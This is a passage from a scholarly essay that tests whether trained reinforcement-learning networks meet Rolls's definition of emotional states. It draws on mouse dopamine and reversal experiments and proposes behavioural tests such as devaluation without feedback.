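The data gave positive evidence that there was no effect. After stimulation, they were about 21 times more likely if the extra dopamine did nothing to the next choice than if it acted like a reward. For inhibition, the figure was about 16. Both techniques changed behaviour in other tests. Mice would poke a port repeatedly to receive the stimulation, inhibition discouraged an action that came just before it, and stimulation at the outcome made mice start the next trial sooner.

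The rewards themselves strongly affected the next choice, so they must have acted by some route other than the dopamine released at the outcome. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model to show how this could work. In the model, a recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex learned to predict what the animal would observe next, and a feedforward network representing the basal ganglia learned values and actions from reward prediction errors.

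With its weights held fixed after training, the network tracked which port was better through its recurrent activity. A simulated burst of dopamine, modelled as a change to the weights in the basal ganglia, made the action just taken more likely in the same situation. A burst after a left choice made left more likely next time. A burst after a poke at the upper port only strengthened poking that port when it was lit, so it didn't change the next choice between left and right. The mice had shown the same pattern.

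The result counts against the version of the 2018 theory that reproduced Stopper's experiment on rats. In that version, a false prediction error changed the network's next choice. Blanco-Pozo's mice did not behave this way, although nobody in these studies ran that version on the mice's task.

The basic design doesn't have this problem, because its network receives the reward as an input. The behavior of Stopper's rats is also easier to explain without the variant. The rats pressed a lever and got the outcome directly, so dopamine at the outcome could strengthen the press they had just made. The two-step task distinguishes these explanations because a second action comes between the choice and the reward.

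Blanco-Pozo's mice also learned much less from a missing reward than from a reward, which matters for Rolls's theory. An ideal observer would learn equally from both, because they are equally informative in this task. How the mice had reached the port affected whether they repeated their first choice after a reward, but made little difference after a missing reward. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the demands of foraging in nature, where finding food and not finding it may not be equally informative.

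Mice that mostly ignore missing rewards would not do well on Rolls's Go-NoGo task. This gives only limited support to his doubts about rodents, because the mice received unreliable rewards and his task uses reliable ones.

### Reversal on new problems

None of the 2018 simulations tested reversal between options that were new to the network. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022) tested reversal between new options in nine mice in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. In each problem, a mouse poked one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward. When the mouse had chosen the better port on 75% of recent trials, the reward probabilities of the two ports swapped. After ten reversals, the experimenters began a new problem by moving the starting port and the choice ports to new positions, until the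 mouse had completed ten problems.

The mice needed fewer trials per reversal as they went through the problems, although each problem required new movements. Their choices also came to depend more on which choices had recently been rewarded. Early on, they needed many reversals to learn the new sequence of pokes, but by the end they learned it within a single reversal. This resembles the improvement in Harlow's monkeys and shows that mice can transfer what they know about reversal to new places. The mice still changed their choices gradually at reversals, and the experiment does not show that they switched after one missing reward.

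Samborska and colleagues then recorded from the brains of trained mice while the mice solved up to three problems a day. They recorded 556 cells from four mice in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is in the inner part of the frontal lobe. Many of these cells kept the same role from one problem to the next. One fired at the starting port wherever it was, and another responded to a reward at any choice port. They also recorded 345 cells from the hippocampus in three other mice. The activity of these cells was more closely tied to particular ports, and some changed what they responded to when the layout changed.

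This suggests how a brain could reuse one reversal procedure. Prefrontal activity could represent the currently rewarded option, while the hippocampus represents which port that is on a given day. The trained networks in the 2018 study had no such division. The recordings began after the mice had stopped improving across problems, so they show how the cells responded in animals that had already learned to reverse, but not how those responses developed.

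### Which parts of the theory remain untested

The best-supported prediction is that dopamine errors should reflect values an animal has inferred, which holds in monkeys and in several tasks with mice. It is also the least specific to the theory, because it follows from the network that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built and would follow from any account in which dopamine cells receive information from a region that infers states.

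Only one experiment, in the mouse OFC, has directly tested the claim that synaptic change sets up a network that then learns quickly through its activity, and the results broadly supported it. Nobody in these studies blocked synaptic strengthening in a macaque that was learning to reverse, so the evidence for primates consists of scans taken before and after training.

Hattori and colleagues showed that strengthening OFC synapses helps mice learn across sessions, but they did not show what causes the strengthening. In the 2018 theory, dopamine prediction errors cause it. This is possible because the OFC and the midbrain area that contains many dopamine cells connect to each other. Researchers could test the theory by blocking dopamine in the OFC while mice learn the task, and then in expert mice. The theory predicts that the block would slow learning but not affect the experts, provided that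 the prefrontal network receives information about the reward by another route.

Even that experiment would not rule out the alternative proposed by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, in which the prefrontal cortex learns by predicting what comes next, whether or not it is rewarding. A hidden state that affects only neutral events, such as which of two tones follows a light, would be more informative, because only an animal that learns by prediction would have reason to track it. But if dopamine also signals errors in predicting events that have no value, as Costa and colleagues found in the striatum of rats, it could train the cortex to make predictions too, and the result could still be hard to interpret.

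## Do the trained networks meet Rolls's condition?

The flexibility condition has two parts. The subject must be responding to getting, missing or losing something for which it can learn arbitrary actions, and the current value of that thing must control what the subject does. There is a simple case that the trained networks meet it:

1. An emotional state is one that an instrumental reinforcer elicits and that guides flexible action towards a goal.
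2. Reward is an instrumental reinforcer for a trained network, even when its weights are fixed.
3. Getting a reward, or missing an expected one, changes the network's activity.
4. The changed activity alters the network's later choices in a flexible way.
5. So the network is in an emotional state.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Rolls's wording restricts the definition to animals, so a strict reading would exclude the networks. The premise about activity is safe because the reward is one of the network's inputs. The claims about reinforcement and flexible choice need more defence, as does the assumption that the activity is the right kind of state.

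### Does a reward still reinforce when the weights are fixed?

In machine learning, a reward reinforces an action when the training algorithm changes the weights to make that action more likely. Wang and colleagues turned off these weight changes before every test. Someone could argue that the reward then reinforced nothing during the tests and was just another input, like the trial number.

But Rolls defines reinforcers by their effect on future behaviour and does not specify what must change inside the learner. The rewards given to the frozen networks meet this definition, because the networks came to choose whichever arm of a bandit was rewarded more often.

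In the two-step task, the networks came to choose action 1 when it was the usual route to reward. A reward that followed an uncommon transition made them less likely to repeat their first action. This looks like an exception, because for Rolls a stimulus that makes a response less likely is a punisher. But that reward depended on the state the network had reached by chance.

The reward signal might still be only a cue. Suppose an engineer trains a network as before but inverts its input signal, so that it is 0 after a win and 1 after a loss, while the training algorithm uses the true rewards. The trained network would prefer the arm that is followed by 0. The network therefore has no built-in preference for an input of 1, and the true reward has no effect once the weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues make the related point that any signal closely correlated with reward would do as the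 input.

On Rolls's account, evolution made some tastes rewarding because they went with nutrients the animal needed, yet the animal works for the taste itself. A drop of food in the mouth is a powerful reward, while food placed straight into the stomach has little rewarding effect. Natural selection determined what counts as a reward before the animal was born, much as training did for the network before its weights were frozen.

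So the premise holds, at least for choices the network was trained on. The simulations do not show whether the signal would also strengthen an action that was never rewarded during training.

### Is there a value between the stimulus and the action?

Rolls argues that a habit needs no emotional state between the stimulus and the response. A critic could call a frozen network an elaborate habit, in which the stimulus is the whole recent series of choices and outcomes. The network would then need no emotional state to switch after a loss.

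The value output can't be used to answer this critic, because in the basic design it is separate from the policy output and has no effect on choices. Any value that guides choices has to be in the recurrent activity. Hattori and colleagues found value signals there, including the sum of the left and right values and the difference between them, and silencing some of the units made their networks rely less on past rewards.

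The silencing shows that recurrent activity carries the record of past rewards to the choice. It does not show that the record takes the form of values, because silencing would also damage a network that stored only a leaning towards one side. The difference signal doesn't show it either, for a mathematical reason. Under the softmax rule,

ln(P_A / P_B) = β(Q_A − Q_B)

so the difference between the values is the log odds of the choice divided by β. Anyone who can read how strongly a network leans towards A can calculate the difference, whether or not the network holds a value for either option.

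The sum is more informative. Values of 0.9 and 0.7 produce the same leaning as values of 0.3 and 0.1 (a 73% chance of choosing the first option if β is 5), but their sums are 1.6 and 0.4. A network that stored only its leaning could not distinguish them. However, actor-critic training, which Hattori and colleagues also used, requires the network to predict reward as well as choose, so its activity could encode the sum even if its choices never use it.

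An experimenter could test whether values guide the network's choices by adding a third option that always gives a reward of 0.5. A network with values of 0.9 and 0.7 for the other two options should ignore the third, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.1 should take it. The experimenter could then find the pattern of activity that tracks the sum of the two values and change it without changing their difference. If raising this activity made the network take the third option less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect, a value would be guiding the choice. Value has a similar role in Rolls's theory, which holds that an animal compares different rewards on a common scale before it acts.

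It is also unclear which part of the model the OFC corresponds to. Hattori and colleagues compare the mouse OFC with the actor, which makes the choices, and suggest that other regions may act as the critic, which evaluates them. Rolls, writing about primates, holds that the OFC itself represents reward value. The mouse recordings are compatible with his view, because the value signals did not merely reflect which side the mouse had licked or whether it got water. Hattori and colleagues could still decode them using only trials with the same choice, or only trials with the same outcome.

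### Five tests

Whether the networks' choices are flexible in Rolls's sense depends on their behaviour. His flexibility condition requires free choice of action and control by current value, which the devaluation test measures. The tests of one-trial reversal, separate states for separate reinforcers, and persistence come from other claims Rolls makes about emotional states.

The dopamine simulation showed that the networks can reverse predicted reward in one trial, but they have not been tested on Rolls's own Go-NoGo task. An experimenter could train networks with the payoffs that Rolls and colleagues used, with a new pair of pictures in each episode, then freeze the weights and test with unfamiliar pictures. After each surprising loss, the picture that used to be bad should appear first half the time. The network passes if it responds to that picture straight away. A network that has only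 learned to avoid whatever just failed will not respond.

Networks trained in this way would probably meet Rolls's condition, because training by reward favours any strategy that earns more reward. This is not certain, since only 14 of 50 networks mastered the Harlow task.

The networks also pass the test of free choice of action, but only for actions they practised in training. Rolls's check is to train opposite actions for the same reward, and the Harlow networks came close to this. The good photograph could be on either side, so the network had to turn its view left or right, step by step, until the photograph was near the centre. The photograph was more like a goal than a trigger for one movement, because the network used opposite movements to reach it.

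But those movements had earned rewards many times, and Rolls has in mind almost any action an animal can perform. A trained network may never try a new action. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each choice, of taking an action that was never rewarded in training, it would not try that action in about 90% of test episodes with 100 choices.

To test whether a network can learn new actions, an experimenter could give it ten keys and shuffle which keys select which pictures during training, but never reward one particular sequence, such as key 3 followed by key 8. In the test, only that sequence would earn the reward. The network would need some guided trials at first, as a rat does when a trainer teaches it a new action. It would pass if it kept using the sequence after the guidance ended, and could then learn the reverse sequence, key 8 followed by key 3.

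Devaluation without feedback is untested. It is the most important of the five tests because it distinguishes action for a goal from a response built up by past rewards. The basic design has nothing to devalue, because its reward is only a number, with no separate outcome, such as food or juice, that could lose its value.

The simulation of changing learning rates came closest to meeting the condition. The size of the reward on each option varied randomly from trial to trial, and the network received the sizes as input before it chose. It could therefore adjust to an option's current worth without first choosing it and getting a smaller reward than predicted. But the input described the options directly, so the network did not need to connect an action with its outcome and the outcome with its present worth.

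A proper test needs outcomes that the network can recognise, such as pellets and juice, each with a reward that falls as the network gets more of it and recovers later. It could go as follows:

1. Train the network on many pairs of outcomes, then freeze the weights.
2. Present two outcomes that were not in training, and let the network learn that the left key produces one and the right key the other.
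3. Remove the keys and give the network the first outcome for free until it is worth nothing.
4. Return the keys and record the first choice.
5. Repeat the test with the second outcome devalued instead.

A network that acts for the outcome should press for whichever outcome still has value. The outcomes must be new, because a network could learn "after free pellets, press right" as a fixed response. Only the first choice counts, because a missing reward on that choice gives the network feedback that could guide later ones. A rat makes only one first choice per feeding, but an experimenter can save the network's activity at that point and rerun the choice thousands of times.

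The networks do not meet Rolls's requirement of distinct states for distinct reinforcers. Wang and colleagues' networks receive all reward as a single number, so they cannot distinguish two outcomes that look the same and have the same value. Rolls accepts that rewards need a common scale so that an animal can choose between them, but he denies that the brain converts them into a common currency. Hunger must raise the value of food without raising the value of water.

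A single prediction error loses even more information. Missing an expected reward of 1 gives an error of 0 − 1 = −1, and an unexpected punishment of −1 gives −1 − 0 = −1. The actor in the two-network variant would therefore receive the same signal for both events. The basic networks can distinguish them because they receive 0 for the missed reward and −1 for the punishment.

This failure comes from the design, and it may not be hard to fix. Song and colleagues' reward-trained network had units that followed the value of one particular juice, so separate signals can appear when a task has separate goods. An experimenter could give a network separate reward channels for food and water, and a need for each that rises over time. With the weights frozen, raising only the need for food should make the network work harder for food but not for water. The experimenter could also copy the activity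 of a network that has just missed food into one that has just missed water. If the second network then looks for food, the two states are distinct and direct it towards different goals.

The last test is persistence after an omitted reward. It comes from Rolls (2018), *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, which says that one function of emotion is to keep behaviour directed at a goal by lasting for minutes or longer after the reinforcing event. The networks pass the memory part of this test, because their choices depend on outcomes from several trials earlier.

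However, the networks may retain only a record of which option is rewarded. Rolls also writes that a missed reward can motivate an animal to work harder, but the simulations did not test this because none of the tasks measured effort. He predicts that effort may rise if further attempts are likely to recover the reward, and may fall if no action can recover it.

To test this, an experimenter could leave twenty empty steps after an expected reward fails to arrive, then offer a key that needs several presses, each with a small penalty. A signal would indicate whether pressing could earn a reward. Control episodes would offer the same key and reward, but without a missed reward beforehand. A network that only weighed the reward against the penalties would press equally in both, so extra pressing after a miss would suggest something like frustration. Training by reward gives a network no reason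 to develop this response unless missed rewards were often recoverable in its training tasks.

### Two hard cases

A very short program can reverse perfectly. It stores one number, p, the probability that A is the good option, updates it by Bayes' rule after each outcome, and chooses A whenever p is above 0.5. If rewards are completely reliable, it switches after one miss. A version for the Go-NoGo task would make no errors beyond the surprising loss. Rolls's volunteers came close to this but made more errors.

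Much of the argument for the networks also applies to the program. Reward alters its later choices, and the change lasts. A version that calculates the value of each option before choosing also has an explicit value between the outcome and the action, which nobody has demonstrated in the networks. But few people would say that the program is frustrated when p falls, so one-trial reversal cannot be sufficient for emotion.

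Someone could reply that the program fails the devaluation test, as it does in this simple form. But the programmer can fix that with a multiplication. Suppose A pays in pellets and B in juice, and w_pellets and w_juice are what each is currently worth:

V_A = w_pellets × (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

V_B = w_juice × (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p))

With p at 0.95 and both worths at 1, the program chooses A. If it is sated with pellets, w_pellets is 0, so V_A is 0 and it immediately chooses B without any feedback. A few more lines of code could add separate needs and a table of which actions produce which outcomes. Anyone who thinks the tests are jointly sufficient for emotion must therefore accept that a fairly short program can have it. The alternative is to treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient and look for a further condition.

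One-trial reversal cannot be necessary for meeting the flexibility condition either. Rolls doubts that rodents can reverse in one trial, but rats meet the condition because they learn arbitrary actions for food and, early in training, stop working for food that has lost its value.

The point holds even if Rolls is wrong about rodents, because his macaques reversed much more slowly with odours than with pictures. It would be odd to say that juice elicits an emotional state in a monkey during the picture task but not during the odour task.

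The networks' most striking result, their fast inference about a target they have not sampled, therefore does not help much in deciding whether they have emotional states. The case for emotional states would be stronger in a network that reversed slowly but passed the devaluation test than in one that reversed at once and failed it.

### Proposals about emotion in artificial learners

In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed computational models that connect emotion with reinforcement learning, and described their survey as the first on the subject. These models usually derive emotion from quantities in the learning process, such as the value function, on the grounds that emotions influence motivation and the choice of actions.

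Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker (2015), in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear*, propose that the learned value of a situation models hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative, because both concern a gain or loss that has not yet happened. They treat joy and distress as similar to the prediction error. In Rolls's example of a gamble on fruit juice, hope would be the 0.5 that he calls motivation, and a missed reward would bring distress of −0.5, which represents disappointment better than Rolls's value of 0.

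However, the proposal fits the frozen networks badly, because in the basic design "hope" and "distress" would name numbers that don't guide anything. In the two-network variant, the error reaches the actor, so "distress" would at least refer to something that changes behaviour.

Other researchers have a different aim, which is for robots to show emotion. Broekens and Chetouani note in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* that people often cannot tell what a learning robot is trying to do, or why. They propose that robots express emotions based on temporal difference learning, which uses prediction errors to update predictions, so that people can follow the learning. These expressions could be useful whether or not the robot has an emotional state.

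Rolls's theory has also entered discussions of machines. In *Edmund Rolls*, a set of lecture slides on Rolls's chapter in *Who Needs Emotions?*, Schubert compares part of the theory with reinforcement learning systems and states a belief that AI agents need both rewards and emotions. An essay on the ethics of artificial reinforcement learning on the website Reducing Suffering quotes Rolls's definition of emotion. It also quotes a passage that describes the processing of good and bad in reward systems and instrumental learning as a good candidate for a capacity that goes with subjective experience. This claim is much stronger than Rolls's, because his definition does not imply that a punisher feels like anything.

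### A lenient and a strict reading of Rolls

On a lenient reading of Rolls's condition, a system is in an emotional state if a reinforcer puts it into a state that guides action towards a goal. The best case for this reading is that Rolls's definition is operational, so an experimenter can apply it by watching behaviour. Rolls also says that genes specify rewards because this leaves the animal free to find its own way to get them. Someone who trains a network by reward does much the same thing. If the arrangement matters because of what it does, it should not matter whether genes or an engineer set the goal.

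Even on the lenient reading, the networks would count as emotional only if the current value of an outcome controlled their choices, which the simulations never tested. A drawback of this reading is that the extended Bayesian program would qualify as well.

On a strict reading, an emotional state needs much more of what Rolls describes in animals, including about 100 primary reinforcers, each with its own state, and bodily needs that change their values. The 2018 chapter also lists functions such as preparing the body for action, communicating with others, forming social bonds and influencing which memories come to mind. The best support for this reading is Rolls's claim that a definition of emotion must refer partly to its functions. Rolls also attributes the variety of human emotions to the many possible combinations of reinforcers and circumstances, and a network with one reward number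 has little of that variety.

Rolls also objects when other researchers use words such as "wanting" and "liking" for animals in which they have measured only reflexes, conditioned responses or habits. The same objection would apply to using "frustration" for a network that has never been given a devaluation test.

But the strict reading can't require every item on the list. A person with a paralysed face has emotions without communicating them by expression, and someone living alone on an island can be afraid without bonding with anyone. It is also hard to defend "an animal with genes" as a requirement rather than a description of the cases Rolls had in mind. A sensible position takes the lenient view of what a system is made of and the strict view of goals. On that position, a network could have emotional states in Rolls's sense, but the existing networks have not been shown to have them.

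Neither reading settles whether a network feels anything. Rolls links conscious feeling to thoughts about one's own step-by-step reasoning, and he allows that goal-directed action could happen without them. A network could pass all five tests, and even have the body, needs and social bonds that the strict reading adds, without having such thoughts. If Rolls is right about consciousness, a network of 48 units trained to choose between two targets almost certainly feels nothing. But he calls his account a hypothesis that "should not be taken to have practical implications".

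Rolls suggests first identifying which brain systems produce the feelings people report, then checking how far similar systems operate in other animals. Researchers could extend this approach to networks, but behavioural tests alone would not be enough.

### The tests side by side

In the table, the habit system has finished learning and only links stimuli with responses. The model-free learner is the simple update rule with one value for each action, and the Bayesian program is the version without the added worths. The macaque's devaluation entry relies on Rolls's general claim about animals that have eaten their fill of a food.

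| Test | Habit system | Model-free learner | Bayesian program | Trained network | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-trial reversal | No | No | Yes, if rewards are reliable | Yes for predicted reward; untested in Rolls's task | Yes with pictures; slow with odours |
| Free choice of action for a goal | No, the response is fixed | Among actions it has tried | Only between its two options | Among practised actions; untested for new ones | Yes |
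| Devaluation without feedback | No | No | No, unless the programmer adds each outcome's worth | Untested | Yes, until a habit forms |
| Distinct states for distinct reinforcers | No | No | No | No | Yes; separate OFC cells respond to missing rewards and to expected punishers |
| Persistence after an omitted reward | No | As a lowered value | As a changed probability | As memory; untested for effort | Yes; one OFC cell fired for about ten seconds |
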